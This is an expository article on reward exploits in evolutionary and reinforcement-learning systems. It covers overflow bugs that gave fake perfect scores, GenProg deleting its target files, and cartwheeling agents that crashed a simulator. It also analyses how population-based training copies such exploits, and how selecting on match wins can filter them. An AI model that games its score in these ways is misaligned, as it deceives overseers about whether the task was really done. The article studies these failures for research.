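In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. A hook on the aircraft catches a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good controller stops the aircraft without putting too much force on it or the pilot. Feldt expected evolving one to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

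The fault was in the calculation of force. A computer that stores a number in a fixed amount of memory may return to zero when the number gets too large, like a car's odometer. The controllers created a force so large that the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which gave them a perfect score for gentleness. Lehman and colleagues do not describe a patch or what evolved after it, but they report that the episode led Feldt to propose using evolution to look for software bugs, an early contribution to what became search-based software engineering.

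### Exploits as free debugging

Lehman and colleagues generalise Feldt's idea, calling such cases "unintended debugging". They argue that exploits can advance research by exposing faults that would otherwise stay in the simulator. Evolution produces behaviour that no human tester would think of, and selection then favours any behaviour that gains from a fault.

Ecoffet and colleagues describe a bug that affected Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game. The score rolled over when a player passed a million points, and the standard software for connecting agents to Atari games treated this as a loss of a million. No earlier agent had scored anywhere near enough to trigger the bug. After the researchers patched it, trained agents averaged 1.73 million points, above the human record of 1.2 million. The bug penalized good play, so it was not an exploit, but it was discovered in the same way.

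A second bug in the same software stopped an agent on its last life from advancing to the next level. One version of Go-Explore had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards, since dying carried no penalty, so it often reached the end of the level on its last life and could not continue. The researchers made the first death end the game for that version.

Debugging of this kind works only if someone notices the exploit. Feldt became suspicious because the results were too good too early. Peter Krcah tried to evolve jumping creatures by scoring how high their centre of gravity rose, but some grew into tall towers. He then scored how far the block that started closest to the ground rose above it. Some scores increased almost tenfold, but watching the creatures showed that they weren't jumping. They had become long poles with heavy heads, and they swung their feet into the air by toppling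 over. The trick would have looked like ordinary progress if it had raised the score by only 2 percent.

A single exploit can also corrupt the scores researchers would use to find it. In one experiment, GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolution, scored candidates by comparing their output with target files. One candidate deleted the files. The scoring program then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers, even though the others had not discovered or copied the exploit. The researchers had to inspect the programs by hand to see that they were still broken.

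Patching an exploit does not always lead to a valid solution. In a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, evolution put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists involved corrected their model, but the next answer broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look at their simulated solutions regularly and to think like an adversary when designing a score. They selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, all from people who had noticed the behavior they reported. The anecdotes show that exploits occur in many kinds of system, but they can't be used to estimate how many go undetected.

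### What an opponent could still add

These cases show that agents do not need opponents to find exploits. Chrabaszcz's agents played only against the built-in enemies of a video game, and Feldt's controllers had no enemies. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) supports the same conclusion for recent systems, attributing reward hacking to capable models optimising imperfect scores and not to particular training choices. If competition amplifies exploits, it must make them appear sooner or produce different ones.

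There is a fairly strong case that opponents lead to different exploits. The tic-tac-toe player that won by crashing other programs needed opponents it could crash, and box surfing became useful only after the hiders had locked the ramps. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) gives a general reason to expect this, which is that better opponents in effect make the environment more complex.

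How quickly exploits are found is much harder to judge. Feldt's controllers found their loophole almost at once, one of three canonical runs found the Q*bert bug, and box surfing took hundreds of millions of games. Those differences could easily come from the bugs themselves, since a single large force can trigger an arithmetic overflow, while box surfing takes a long series of correct moves.

No known study trains agents on the same flawed task with and without an opponent and then counts exploits. The closest, *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (Kim, 2026), measured the quality of legal arguments. In one version of the training, a language model earned extra reward when its argument survived an attack by a frozen earlier copy of itself. The other version had no attacker but was otherwise the same. A separate model compared the arguments without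 being told which version produced each one. It chose the competitive version's argument 28 times and the other's 29 times, with 9 ties. With a stronger attacker, the result was 32 to 32, with 2 ties.

These were small pilot experiments, and Kim acknowledges that they cannot rule out a modest benefit from competition. Competition had shown a 29 percent advantage in an early test on 18 cases, but it did slightly worse when the set grew to 29 cases.

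Kim also found a fault in the reward for surviving an attack. The reward depended on the attacker citing the same legal authorities as the model answer, but a competent attacker cites the law that favours the other side. The attack then had almost no effect on the score, which measured little more than how many of the expected authorities the argument contained. The problem had not been visible with an earlier attacker, which drifted out of its role and cited the expected authorities itself. A similar experiment on exploits would have the same problem, since changing the opponent can also change what the score measures.

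## Population-based training and the spread of one agent's discovery

The evolution strategy that found the Q*bert bug blended its best networks, which diluted any one network's trick. Population-based training (PBT) instead copies whole networks, so one agent's discovery could reach the entire population after a few rounds. This follows from the algorithm, but the evidence that reward exploits actually spread this way is weaker.

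### Train, evaluate, copy, perturb

For reinforcement learning, Jaderberg and colleagues used populations of 10 to 80 agents that started with different random weights and hyperparameters. Every agent repeats four steps until training ends:

1. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning for 1 to 10 million steps, using its current hyperparameters.
2. The program averages the agent's rewards over its last ten episodes, where an episode is one complete game or attempt at a task. This average is the selection score.
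3. A copying rule compares the agent with others. If it does too badly, it replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better agent.
4. An agent that has just copied changes each hyperparameter at random, for example by multiplying it by 0.8 or 1.2, and goes back to training.

Each agent saves its weights and latest score in shared storage, where the others can read them when they are due to compare scores, so the agents do not wait for one another.

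The paper tested two copying rules on these agents. Truncation selection ranks the population by average reward, and an agent in the bottom 20 percent copies a randomly chosen agent from the top 20 percent. The other rule compares an agent with one other agent picked at random, applying Welch's t-test to the last ten episodes of both. The test divides the difference between the two averages by a measure of how much the scores vary, so a large difference may not pass if it comes from a few extreme results. The weaker agent copies the stronger one only if the difference passes.

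In experiments on networks that generate images, Jaderberg and colleagues also tried a binary tournament. Each network is again compared with one other picked at random, but it copies the other network whenever that network has a higher score, even if the difference is tiny.

### What travels with the weights

On DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional tasks such as finding a goal in a maze, PBT with 40 agents raised the average final score from 93 to 106 percent of human performance. Jaderberg and colleagues credit part of this gain to better hyperparameters and part to luck. An agent that happens to explore in the right place learns something the others have missed, and PBT quickly copies its weights to more of the population. This helps when the agent has found a legitimate way to do the task. But PBT chooses which agents to copy by score alone, so it treats an agent that exploits a scoring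 bug the same way as one that finds a clever route through a maze.

They also ran PBT with parts of the copying step switched off, using 20 agents on four of the tasks. Agents that copied only weights beat agents without PBT on two tasks and did worse on the other two. Agents that copied only hyperparameters did better on one task, about equally well on another and much worse on two. Agents that copied both beat agents without PBT on all four tasks.

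An exploit is learned behaviour, so it is stored in the weights. An agent that receives only hyperparameters still has to find the bug itself, although settings that suited the first discoverer may make this easier.

The paper also includes family trees for two runs, one on an Atari game and one with image generators. In both, all the final agents descended from a single initial agent. This shared ancestry is limited evidence that one agent's discovery takes over, because copying can end a line of descent but never start a new one. Only one line would eventually remain even if the scores were pure noise.

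The founder also had random weights, so it had no discovery to pass on. The spread of exploits depends on how late in training the final agents still shared an ancestor, because they could all inherit whatever that ancestor had learned. Jaderberg and colleagues note that large rival groups survived for a long time in both runs before one replaced the others.

### A takeover in seven rounds

The following idealised calculation, which does not come from the PBT paper, shows how fast an exploit could spread if nothing impeded it. Call an agent that uses the exploit a carrier, and suppose that a population of 40 contains one. Suppose also that the exploit always ranks carriers above all other agents, that copied networks perform it as well as the original, and that further training does not remove it. All agents go through the copying step at the same time.

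Under truncation selection, the bottom eight agents copy from the top eight, which at first include one carrier of the exploit. Each copying agent has a one-in-eight chance of picking the carrier, so the expected number of new carriers is 8 × 1/8 = 1. With two carriers at the top, the expected number is two, and with four it is four. Once there are eight carriers, they fill the top group and every copy adds another, so the total rises by eight a round until every agent has the exploit.

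In a binary tournament, an agent stays free of the exploit only if it did not have it before and also picks a partner without it. If q is the share of agents without the exploit, the share in the next round is therefore about q². Starting from 1 − 1/40, the share after n rounds is about

(1 − 1/40)^(2^n).

For comparison, suppose agents never copy each other and each has a 1 percent chance per round of finding the exploit independently. The table shows the expected number of agents that have the exploit.

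| Round | Truncation selection | Binary tournament | No copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 24 | 22.2 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 32 | 32.1 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 40 | 38.4 | 3.6 |

Without copying, half the population would have the exploit only after 67 rounds.

The columns for copying use each round's expected number as the actual one, which makes the takeover look a little faster and much smoother than it would be. Under truncation selection, for example, there is a 34 percent chance that none of the eight copying agents picks the carrier in the first round. This only delays the takeover, because the carrier stays at the top and there are eight more chances to copy it in the next round.

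In the Atari experiments, each agent trained for 250 million steps. At one comparison every 1 to 10 million steps, that allows 25 to 250 rounds, so a seven-round takeover would take 3 to 28 percent of the training time.

The assumption that agents with the exploit always rank first matters a great deal. Under truncation selection, an exploit that lifts an agent from the bottom of the ranking to the middle does not spread, because agents copy only from the top fifth. Under a binary tournament, weaker agents would still copy it.

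Copies may also perform worse than the original. In the Atari family tree, some agents scored far below the agent they had copied after they changed their hyperparameters and resumed training, even late in the run. An exploit that depends on precise timing could easily be lost this way, though the failed copy would then fall to the bottom of the ranking and soon copy again.

### Exploits that work three times in ten

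Many exploits are unreliable, and here the choice of copying rule makes a real difference. Suppose that a carrier earns a bonus B in three of its last ten episodes and otherwise scores exactly the same as everybody else. Its average is then ahead by 0.3B. The uncertainty in that average, its standard error, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 × B² / 9) ≈ 0.153B,

and the t-test divides the first number by the second, which gives 1.96.

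The size of the bonus cancels out, so an exploit worth a million points passes the test no more easily than one worth ten. At the usual 5 percent level, the exploit fails the two-sided test, which requires a value of 2.26, but passes the one-sided test, which checks only whether the other agent is better and requires 1.83. If the exploit works in four episodes out of ten, the value is 2.45 and it passes both.

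Ranking by average reward has no such safeguard. If B is large enough, a lead of 0.3B puts the carrier first however erratic its scores are. The Q*bert bug, for example, worked in only about 8 of 30 games but yielded nearly a million points each time. Over ten games, the chance of at least one success is more than 95 percent, and a single success would bring a player's average to about 100,000, far above any ordinary score.

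The t-test slows the spread of such an exploit but does not stop it. An exploit that works 30 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of working at least four times in ten episodes, which is enough to pass even the two-sided test. With the other assumptions of the takeover calculation unchanged, more than half the population would have the exploit by round 12, compared with round 5 in a binary tournament.

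A longer comparison removes the obstacle. Stepleton, Pascanu and colleagues (2018), in *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks*, used PBT with nine agents on memory tests and applied the t-test to the last 3,000 episodes. Over that many episodes, an exploit that works 30 percent of the time would produce a t-value of about 36. A long sample protects well against copying an agent that was merely lucky, but not against copying an exploit that works in nearly a third of episodes, because that exploit does raise the average score.

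Stepleton and colleagues dealt with one kind of cheating by changing the environment instead. In their experience, agents in elaborate three-dimensional worlds can avoid using their memory by storing information in their surroundings. For example, an agent might keep to one side of a corridor to mark which way to turn at the end. The researchers therefore built simple grid worlds, one of which holds the agent motionless in a "limbo" for 280 steps between the clue and the choice. The agent cannot use its position as a reminder, so there is no such exploit for a copying rule to spread.

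### When selection corrects a bad reward

The agents in these calculations learn from and compete on the same flawed score. PBT lets engineers separate the two, and Jaderberg and colleagues use a toy example to show what this can achieve. An agent consists of just two numbers, θ₀ and θ₁, and its true score is

Q = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²).

The best possible score is 1.2, with both numbers at zero. The program can measure Q but cannot train on it. Agents instead improve a substitute,

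1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²),

in which h₀ and h₁ are hyperparameters. One agent has h = (1, 0), so its substitute rewards it for shrinking θ₀ and ignores θ₁. The other has h = (0, 1) and the opposite blind spot. Both start at θ = (0.9, 0.9), where Q is −0.42.

If the two agents train separately, the first brings θ₀ down to zero and leaves θ₁ at 0.9. Its substitute score reaches its maximum of 1.2, while its true score is only 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. The second agent ends up equally far from the best solution. With PBT, the agent with the lower Q copies the other's position every four training steps and then slightly changes the direction in which it improves. An agent that copies a position where θ₀ has already shrunk can go on to shrink θ₁, so the pair reaches the best solution. Copying produces most of the improvement, with only a little coming from the changes of direction.

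The correction works because PBT ranks the agents by Q. If it ranked each agent by its own substitute, both would score 1.2 and neither would appear to need correction.

The example is also milder than a real reward exploit can be. Each substitute leaves something out, but every training step that improves it also improves Q, whereas a real exploit can make the true score worse. Selection on Q should still remove such an exploit, but only if at least one agent in the population still does the task properly, because otherwise there is no better agent to copy.

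In practice nobody has a formula for the true score, so engineers use a second imperfect one. For their image generators, Jaderberg and colleagues used two versions of the Inception score, which is high when an image classifier recognises each generated picture with confidence and the pictures cover many categories. They chose which generators to copy using a classifier trained on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. They reported the standard score, which uses a different classifier trained on the larger ImageNet collection. They explain that selecting on the standard score might have fitted the generators to that score.

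PBT with truncation selection raised the selection score from 6.38 to 6.80 and the reported score from 6.45 to 6.89, so the whole gain carried over to the reported score. Truncation selection and the binary tournament had nearly equal selection scores, at 6.80 and 6.77, but their reported scores were further apart, at 6.89 and 6.74.

In the PBT translation experiments, networks were selected by how closely their German translations of one set of news articles matched human translations, as measured by BLEU. This score rose by 0.52 points, but the BLEU score on a separate test set rose by only 0.35. The two sets may simply differ in difficulty, but a smaller gain on unseen text would also be expected if some of the improvement was specific to the articles used for selection.

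A second score helps only where its flaws differ from those of the first. The two Inception scores use different classifiers, so a picture that exploits a quirk of one may score poorly on the other. Neither score would reveal a flaw in the basic idea of grading pictures by how confidently a classifier recognises them. DeepMind later separated learning from selection more thoroughly for its Capture the Flag agents, which evolved their own internal rewards.

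### Cartwheels that broke a simulator

The closest documented case of an exploit in a PBT population comes from *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021). The researchers tuned the hyperparameters of PETS, an agent that learns to predict how its surroundings respond and uses those predictions to plan its actions. One task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated runner in MuJoCo earns reward for moving forward quickly.

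Some agents learned to cartwheel instead of run, and they built up so much speed that the numbers in the simulator overflowed and the program broke down. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call the solution exploitative in their plain-language account, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, and quote MuJoCo's warning that the simulation had become unstable. The tuned agents received about ten times as much reward as agents with hyperparameters chosen by a human expert.

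PBT did especially well when it tuned the settings for learning the predictions. The five best agents averaged a score of around 50,000, whereas most configurations tried by methods without copying learned nothing useful. The researchers stopped plotting a method's results once a third of its agents had crashed the simulator. They suggest that PBT may have succeeded because the copying step passed good behaviour on to other agents, and because PBT spent more of its search near hyperparameters that were already working.

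Other results from the same study fit less well with a takeover. When PBT tuned the planning settings instead, only a few agents learned to cartwheel, although the takeover calculation suggests that the trick should soon have spread to the whole population. These agents may have discovered it late in the run, or their copies may not have been able to perform it. The exploit also did not depend on copying. The researchers later used the hyperparameters from the searches to train new agents without a population to copy from, and some of these also hit the overflow bug.

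Zhang and colleagues did not trace which agents had copied the cartwheelers, and no published study appears to have followed a reward exploit as it spread between agents under PBT. The claim that PBT spreads exploits is therefore an inference from how the algorithm works, how ordinary lucky discoveries spread, and the family trees. Researchers have measured the spread of exploits directly in program search with language models, where the search copies and edits programs rather than neural networks.

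The cheetah study also gives a reason to doubt that copying weights is always enough. PETS keeps a record of its past experience and continually retrains on it. When weak agents copied a stronger agent's weights but kept their own records, the best agents' scores fell by 25 percent in the planning experiments and by 75 percent in the prediction experiments. This may be because an agent whose record contains no cartwheels soon loses the ability to predict them. But the paper reports only scores for this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from lost cartwheels.

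A variant of PBT prevented the exploit by accident. It allowed agents to return to an earlier saved state after a sharp drop in performance. In the planning experiments, this quickly got rid of agents that stumbled or fell, and the whole population reliably learned to run fast. A cartwheel begins as a fall, so the agents never had the chance to develop a fall into a cartwheel. The same rule would block a legitimate skill that lowers an agent's performance before improving it.

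### Early winners that crowd out better behaviour

PBT copies whatever scores best at the moment, which may not score best in the end. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) illustrate this problem in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* using the learning rate, the hyperparameter that sets how far each adjustment moves the weights. Lowering it usually improves performance at once, so PBT lowers it from the start of training. Good hand-designed schedules keep it high for much longer and finish with better networks.

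Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, compared PBT with random search on five simulated walking and running tasks. Random search trains the same number of agents with different hyperparameters but never copies one agent over another. After 50 million steps, the two methods were close on most tasks, and PBT was well ahead on one, a two-legged walker. After a billion steps, PBT had fallen behind on four of the five, and it scored 3,870 on the walker against 7,005 for random search.

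One PBT run on a humanoid figure stopped improving after 340 million steps. Doulazmi and colleagues attribute this to solutions such as running on one leg, which work fairly well but are hard to leave because almost any change lowers the score. PBT sometimes fell behind even when all agents had the same fixed hyperparameters and copied only weights. Poor tuning cannot explain that result, which they attribute to the loss of variety from repeatedly copying the same few agents.

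Running on one leg is a poor solution rather than a reward exploit, since a better gait earns more. *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a case closer to an exploit. A one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but agents often just stood up and collected the reward for not falling over. Copying agents less often early in training reduced the problem, presumably because those learning to hop had more time before the standing ones replaced them.

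That remedy works only if the intended behaviour eventually scores higher. Hopping eventually outscores standing still, so a delay is enough. If an exploit remains the best-scoring behaviour however long the other agents train, as the Q*bert bug probably would, it will still spread through the population after the delay.

### Burn-in periods, thresholds and population size

Engineers have restricted the copying step in several ways, mostly to preserve variety rather than to stop exploits. In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained a population of 24 agents on 30 DeepMind Lab tasks at once and allowed no copying during the first 20 million frames, so that a burst of early adaptation wouldn't make the agents too similar. An exploit found during this period stays with the agent that found it, which gives the others time to learn better behaviour. If none of them outscores that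 agent by the time copying begins, the exploit spreads.

After the burn-in, an agent copied another only if the other's score was at least 5 percentage points higher. The score was the average performance over the 30 tasks, with each task capped at 100 percent of the human level. An exploit that took an agent from random play to the cap on one task therefore added at most 100/30 = 3.3 percentage points, however much reward it earned. This was too little to trigger a copy by itself, but it could still push an agent that was already ahead past the threshold.

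*Sample Factory* (2020), a system for training agents in three-dimensional games, uses a different threshold. An agent copies the best agent in its population of eight only if its own win rate is less than half as high. Since no win rate can exceed 100 percent, an agent that wins more than half its games never copies, however well an exploit works for another agent. Agents below the threshold have little protection, because they all copy the same network and a single round can spread an exploit to all of them.

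Doulazmi and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both fast and slow copying. They split 32 agents into four groups whose members copy one another every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps, and a weak agent can also copy the network of a better one from another group. When a network moves from a faster group to a slower one, its hyperparameters are not copied, which keeps hasty tuning from spreading. This method beat PBT and random search on all five tasks, and on the walker it reached 9,545 after a billion steps.

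Separate groups would help less against an exploit that always scores highest. If agents in a population of 40 copied each other only once every 50 million steps, the seven-round takeover would need 350 million steps instead of 7 million, which still fits easily into a billion. Transfers between groups would speed up the takeover because they move high-scoring weights, which would contain the exploit.

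A larger population is the most common remedy for lost variety. Jaderberg and colleagues found that with ten agents or fewer, PBT gave erratic and sometimes poor results because the population got stuck. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, PBT did slightly worse than training without copying with 10 agents, but with 80 agents it scored 9,001, compared with 6,506 without copying. They recommend at least 20 to 40 agents.

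Size does much less to slow an exploit that scores highest. With truncation at 20 percent, carriers double until they fill the top fifth and then need four more rounds, so a population of N agents falls in about

log₂(N/5) + 4

rounds. That is seven rounds for 40 agents and eight for 80. Meanwhile, if each agent has a 1 percent chance per round of finding the exploit, doubling the population from 40 to 80 cuts the average wait for the first discovery from about three rounds to about two. That roughly cancels the extra round that the exploit needs to spread.

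## Capture the Flag agents with evolved internal rewards

A larger population does little to slow an exploit that raises the selection score, so a better defence is to select on a score that the exploit does not raise. DeepMind took this approach when it combined self-play with PBT to train agents for Capture the Flag, a team mode of the video game Quake III Arena. Each agent learns from its own private set of rewards while playing against the others, but PBT copies whichever agents win matches. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) described the system, and *Science* published the work in 2019.

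### Why winning was not enough of a reward

Each team tries to take the flag from the other team's base and carry it home. Tagged players drop any flag they are carrying and return to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents trained in teams of two on computer-generated maps that changed from match to match. They saw only what a player would see on the screen.

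An agent makes 4,500 decisions in a match and finds out only at the end whether its team has won. When an agent trained by self-play on that result alone, it learned nothing and stayed near the level of random play. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning usually discounts delayed rewards. These agents multiplied a reward by 0.99 for every step of delay, at 15 steps a second. For a decision made one minute before the end, the result therefore counts for only

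0.99^900 ≈ 0.0001

of its full value, and for decisions in the first half of the match it counts for practically nothing.

The usual remedy is to add *shaping rewards*, smaller rewards for events that tend to lead to success. Quake's point system provides a ready-made set. A player gets 6 points for capturing the flag, 5 when a teammate captures it, 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying a flag, and 1 each for tagging any other opponent, picking up the enemy flag, or returning their own flag.

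These points are much easier to learn from, but an agent can collect them without winning. Discounting strengthens the incentive to do so, because a capture 20 seconds away is worth only 6 × 0.99^300 ≈ 0.3 points to these agents, less than a tag they can make now.

The scoreboard also contains a loophole. A defender who tags an approaching opponent gets 1 point, but one who lets the opponent take the flag, then tags them and returns it, gets 3. The defender loses no points if the opponent escapes and scores. These rewards encourage defenders to let opponents take the flag, though Jaderberg and colleagues do not describe agents that farmed points this way.

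### Which agent gets copied

Suppose two agents learn from the scoreboard's points. The "guard" has found the loophole, and the "runner" goes for the enemy flag. Each plays a match against the same opponents, with a copy of itself as its teammate. The table shows invented figures for one player on each team.

| Event | Points each | Guard | Runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags an opponent carrying the flag | 2 | 12 | 0 |
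| Returns own flag | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Tags another opponent | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Picks up the enemy flag | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Captures the flag | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Teammate captures the flag | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total points** | | **36** | **30** |
| **Match result** | | **Lost 0–3** | **Won 4–1** |

If the selection score is the reward each agent collects, the runner copies the guard and the exploit spreads. If the selection score is wins, and these results are typical, the guard copies the runner and loses the exploit.

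Further training could turn the new copy back into a guard, however, because it still learns from the same points, and guarding gets 6 more of them than running. A penalty of c points for every capture the team concedes would prevent this if c is greater than 3. The guard would then get 36 − 3c points, fewer than the runner's 30 − c. An agent with such a penalty learns to win by following its own reward, so selection on wins favours the penalty as well.

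### How the population evolved its rewards

The system recognises 13 events, including conceding a capture, and every agent has its own table of what each event is worth. The designers decided which events should earn a reward and which a penalty, and the initial sizes were random numbers between 0.1 and 10. If ρₜ is what happens in the game at step t and w is the agent's table, the agent learns to maximise the expected value of

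Σ 0.99ᵗ w(ρₜ),

while selection favours tables and hyperparameters that make the agent's team more likely to win.

The population had 30 agents, each of which trained for about 450,000 matches. To set up a match, the program picked one agent at random and then drew three others, preferring agents of similar strength. If P is the chance that the first agent beats a candidate, the candidate's chance of selection was proportional to

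exp(−(P − 0.5)² / (2σ²)), with σ = 1/6.

A candidate that the first agent would beat 90 percent of the time was therefore about 18 times less likely to play than one of equal strength. The program then divided the four agents into teams at random. Close matches give informative results, since there is little to learn about either agent from a win over a much weaker opponent.

The program estimated agents' strength with Elo ratings, a system from chess used to predict how often one player will beat another. It periodically compared an agent with another picked at random and estimated how often two copies of one would beat two copies of the other. According to Jaderberg and colleagues, if an agent's chance of winning was below 70 percent, "the losing agent" copied the better one. They probably mean that the weaker agent copied the stronger when the stronger would win at least 70 percent of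 the time, since the literal wording would include pairs that are almost equal. A 70 percent chance of winning corresponds to a gap of about 74 Elo points between the two agents.

The copying agent took over the other's network, internal rewards and hyperparameters. Each of the 13 reward weights then had a 5 percent chance of rising or falling by 20 percent, so there was a 51 percent chance that a copy inherited them all unchanged. Repeated changes could shrink a weight towards zero but never change its sign, so evolution could adjust how much an event mattered but not whether it was rewarded or penalised. After copying, an agent could not copy again for 1,000 matches.

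Selecting agents by internal reward would have failed even without a loophole. An agent whose reward weights all rose by 20 percent would collect 20 percent more reward for the same play, so the population would evolve larger weights without playing better. Agents that set their own rewards need to be selected by an outside measure, such as match results.

During training, the weight on picking up the enemy flag fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. The agents also spent more time defending their base towards the end. This fits the idea that selection reduces rewards that have stopped helping agents win, but doesn't prove it. Population-based training copies each agent's rewards together with its network, so a weight can spread because it belonged to an agent that was winning for other reasons.

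### What the ablations measured

*Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's plain-language account (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), shows the finished agents reaching an Elo rating of nearly 1,600. Wan (2019), reporting for the technology news site Synced, puts strong human players at 1,300 and average ones at 1,050. An agent trained by self-play with the scoreboard's fixed points as its reward peaked below the strong humans. However, the finished agents differed from it in several ways, including a network with a fast and a slow part that helped them use memory.

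A separate test makes these changes easier to tell apart. Pairs of agents played "fetch", which is Capture the Flag without opponents, on unfamiliar maps. They had not trained on fetch.

| Training method | Average flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, scoreboard points | 9 |
| PBT, scoreboard points | 14 |
| PBT, evolved rewards | 23 |
| PBT, evolved rewards, fast-and-slow network | 37 |

The step from 9 to 14 combines the effects of copying, tuned hyperparameters and more varied teammates and opponents. The step from 14 to 23 is a cleaner comparison because both versions used PBT and selected on wins, but only the second evolved its rewards.

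This is good evidence that evolved rewards help, but not that they help by removing exploits. The scoreboard awards no points for 7 of the 13 events, so agents with evolved rewards may simply have had more to learn from. Agents that farm tags would do badly at fetch, but so would agents that navigate poorly. Jaderberg and colleagues did not count farming in either version or train a population selected on reward instead of wins, so the filtering effect in the guard-and-runner example remains an inference.

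### Footballers that stopped chasing the ball

A football experiment shows in more detail how agents outgrew a flawed reward. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained 32 simulated players in two-against-two matches. Besides rewards for goals, the agents received shaping rewards for moving towards the ball and for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. Liu and colleagues warn that badly chosen weights for these rewards would produce degenerate behaviour.

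The first reward is easy to exploit in principle. It equals the player's speed towards the ball, or zero if the player is moving away. For a stationary ball, this adds up to the distance covered, so a five-metre run towards it earns 5 units before weighting and discounting. The player loses no reward by running back, so it can repeat the trip without ever touching the ball. If moving away counted as negative speed, the round trip would earn zero.

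Early in training, the players rushed at the ball and teammates crowded around it, but Liu and colleagues do not report them running back and forth. Selection used Elo ratings from match results. An agent copied another if its expected win rate against that agent was below 47 percent, a gap of only about 21 Elo points. The weight on moving towards the ball soon fell relative to the other rewards. The players gradually chased the ball less, spread out more and made more long passes.

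The order of events fits the idea that selection on wins was correcting the reward. But ordinary learning could also have contributed, because agents that get better at scoring have more to gain from the rewards for goals. Liu and colleagues did not train a comparison group with fixed shaping weights, so it is unclear how much the evolving weights mattered.

PBT can also have too many reward weights to tune. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), researchers added more shaping rewards to encourage teamwork, and the players performed worse overall. The ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30 percent more slowly. PBT appeared to tune the larger set of weights poorly, possibly because the population had only 16 agents.

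### A Doom duel and a score that stopped working

*Sample Factory* used a similar system for one-on-one matches in the shooting game Doom. Its eight agents earned reward for kills, damage to opponents and new weapons, and lost reward for dying or switching weapons too often. Selection depended only on whether an agent outscored its opponent, with 1 for a win and 0 for anything else.

Every 5 million frames, the program could alter the reward weights and other settings of the bottom 70 percent of agents, whether or not they copied another agent. Each setting had a 15 percent chance of changing by a factor of 1.2. In the paper's main text, every agent with less than half the best agent's win rate copies that agent. The appendix gives a different rule, which would spread an exploit more slowly. Each agent in the worst 30 percent copies a randomly chosen agent from the best 30 percent if that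 agent's win rate is at least 35 percentage points higher.

The researchers also trained eight agents against Doom's scripted opponents. These agents soon won every match, so the researchers could no longer rank them by wins and selected them by number of kills instead. Under self-play the opponents improve too, so match results remain useful for selection.

In 100 matches between the best agent from each population, the self-play agent won 78, lost 3 and tied 19. The researchers think the other agent had learned to beat one type of opponent. The result supports training against varied, improving opponents, but it cannot show whether wins are a better selection score than kills, because the two populations differed in both opponents and selection score. The researchers did not count reward exploits, so the result is not direct evidence about them.

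### Exploits that win matches

Selecting on wins filters out exploits of the internal reward that make an agent lose matches, but exploits of the game that help it win remain, and PBT then copies them. For example, if the hide-and-seek seekers had trained in a population selected on wins, box surfing would have been an advantage.

The Capture the Flag designers anticipated one such flaw. They rotated each indoor map by a random amount so that agents could not use the background sky to navigate. They had to block this trick themselves because it could have helped agents find flags faster and win more often, so neither opponents nor the copying step would have selected against it.

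The agents' fast reactions raise a milder version of the same problem. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans, and 80 percent of their attempts succeeded, compared with 48 percent for humans. This speed makes a win weaker evidence of good strategy, though it is not a bug. DeepMind later trained agents that saw the game with a delay of 267 milliseconds, and strong human players still won only 21 percent of their games against them.

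Wins also depend on the opponent. Two professional game testers practised against a fixed pair of agents on one complicated map. After six hours they could win consistently by learning the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every match, they won only 25 percent of the time. Other agents in the population had evidently not exploited those predictable routes enough for selection on match results to remove them.

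A single rating can mislead even when the results behind it are accurate. Liu and colleagues found three football teams that formed a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Their Elo ratings implied that team B would beat team A 62 percent of the time, but B won only about 40 percent of their matches. A copying rule that relied on those ratings could have replaced A with B, removing the opponent that B usually failed to beat.

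## The AlphaStar league and its exploiter agents

Replacing weaker agents with copies of the winners can remove the only opponent that still exposes a weakness. DeepMind's AlphaStar league for StarCraft II keeps frozen copies of such opponents for its agents to play against later. The league's exploiter agents would get the same reward for winning through a bug in the game as for exploiting a bad strategy, so they could make the other agents more robust, find bugs sooner, or both.

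### Who plays whom

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each plays one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. Vinyals and colleagues gave the agents +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, regardless of how long the game took.

Twelve agents trained at the same time, four for each race. They regularly added frozen copies of themselves, called players, to the league, creating almost 900 players in 44 days.

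| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | When it adds a copy to the league | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
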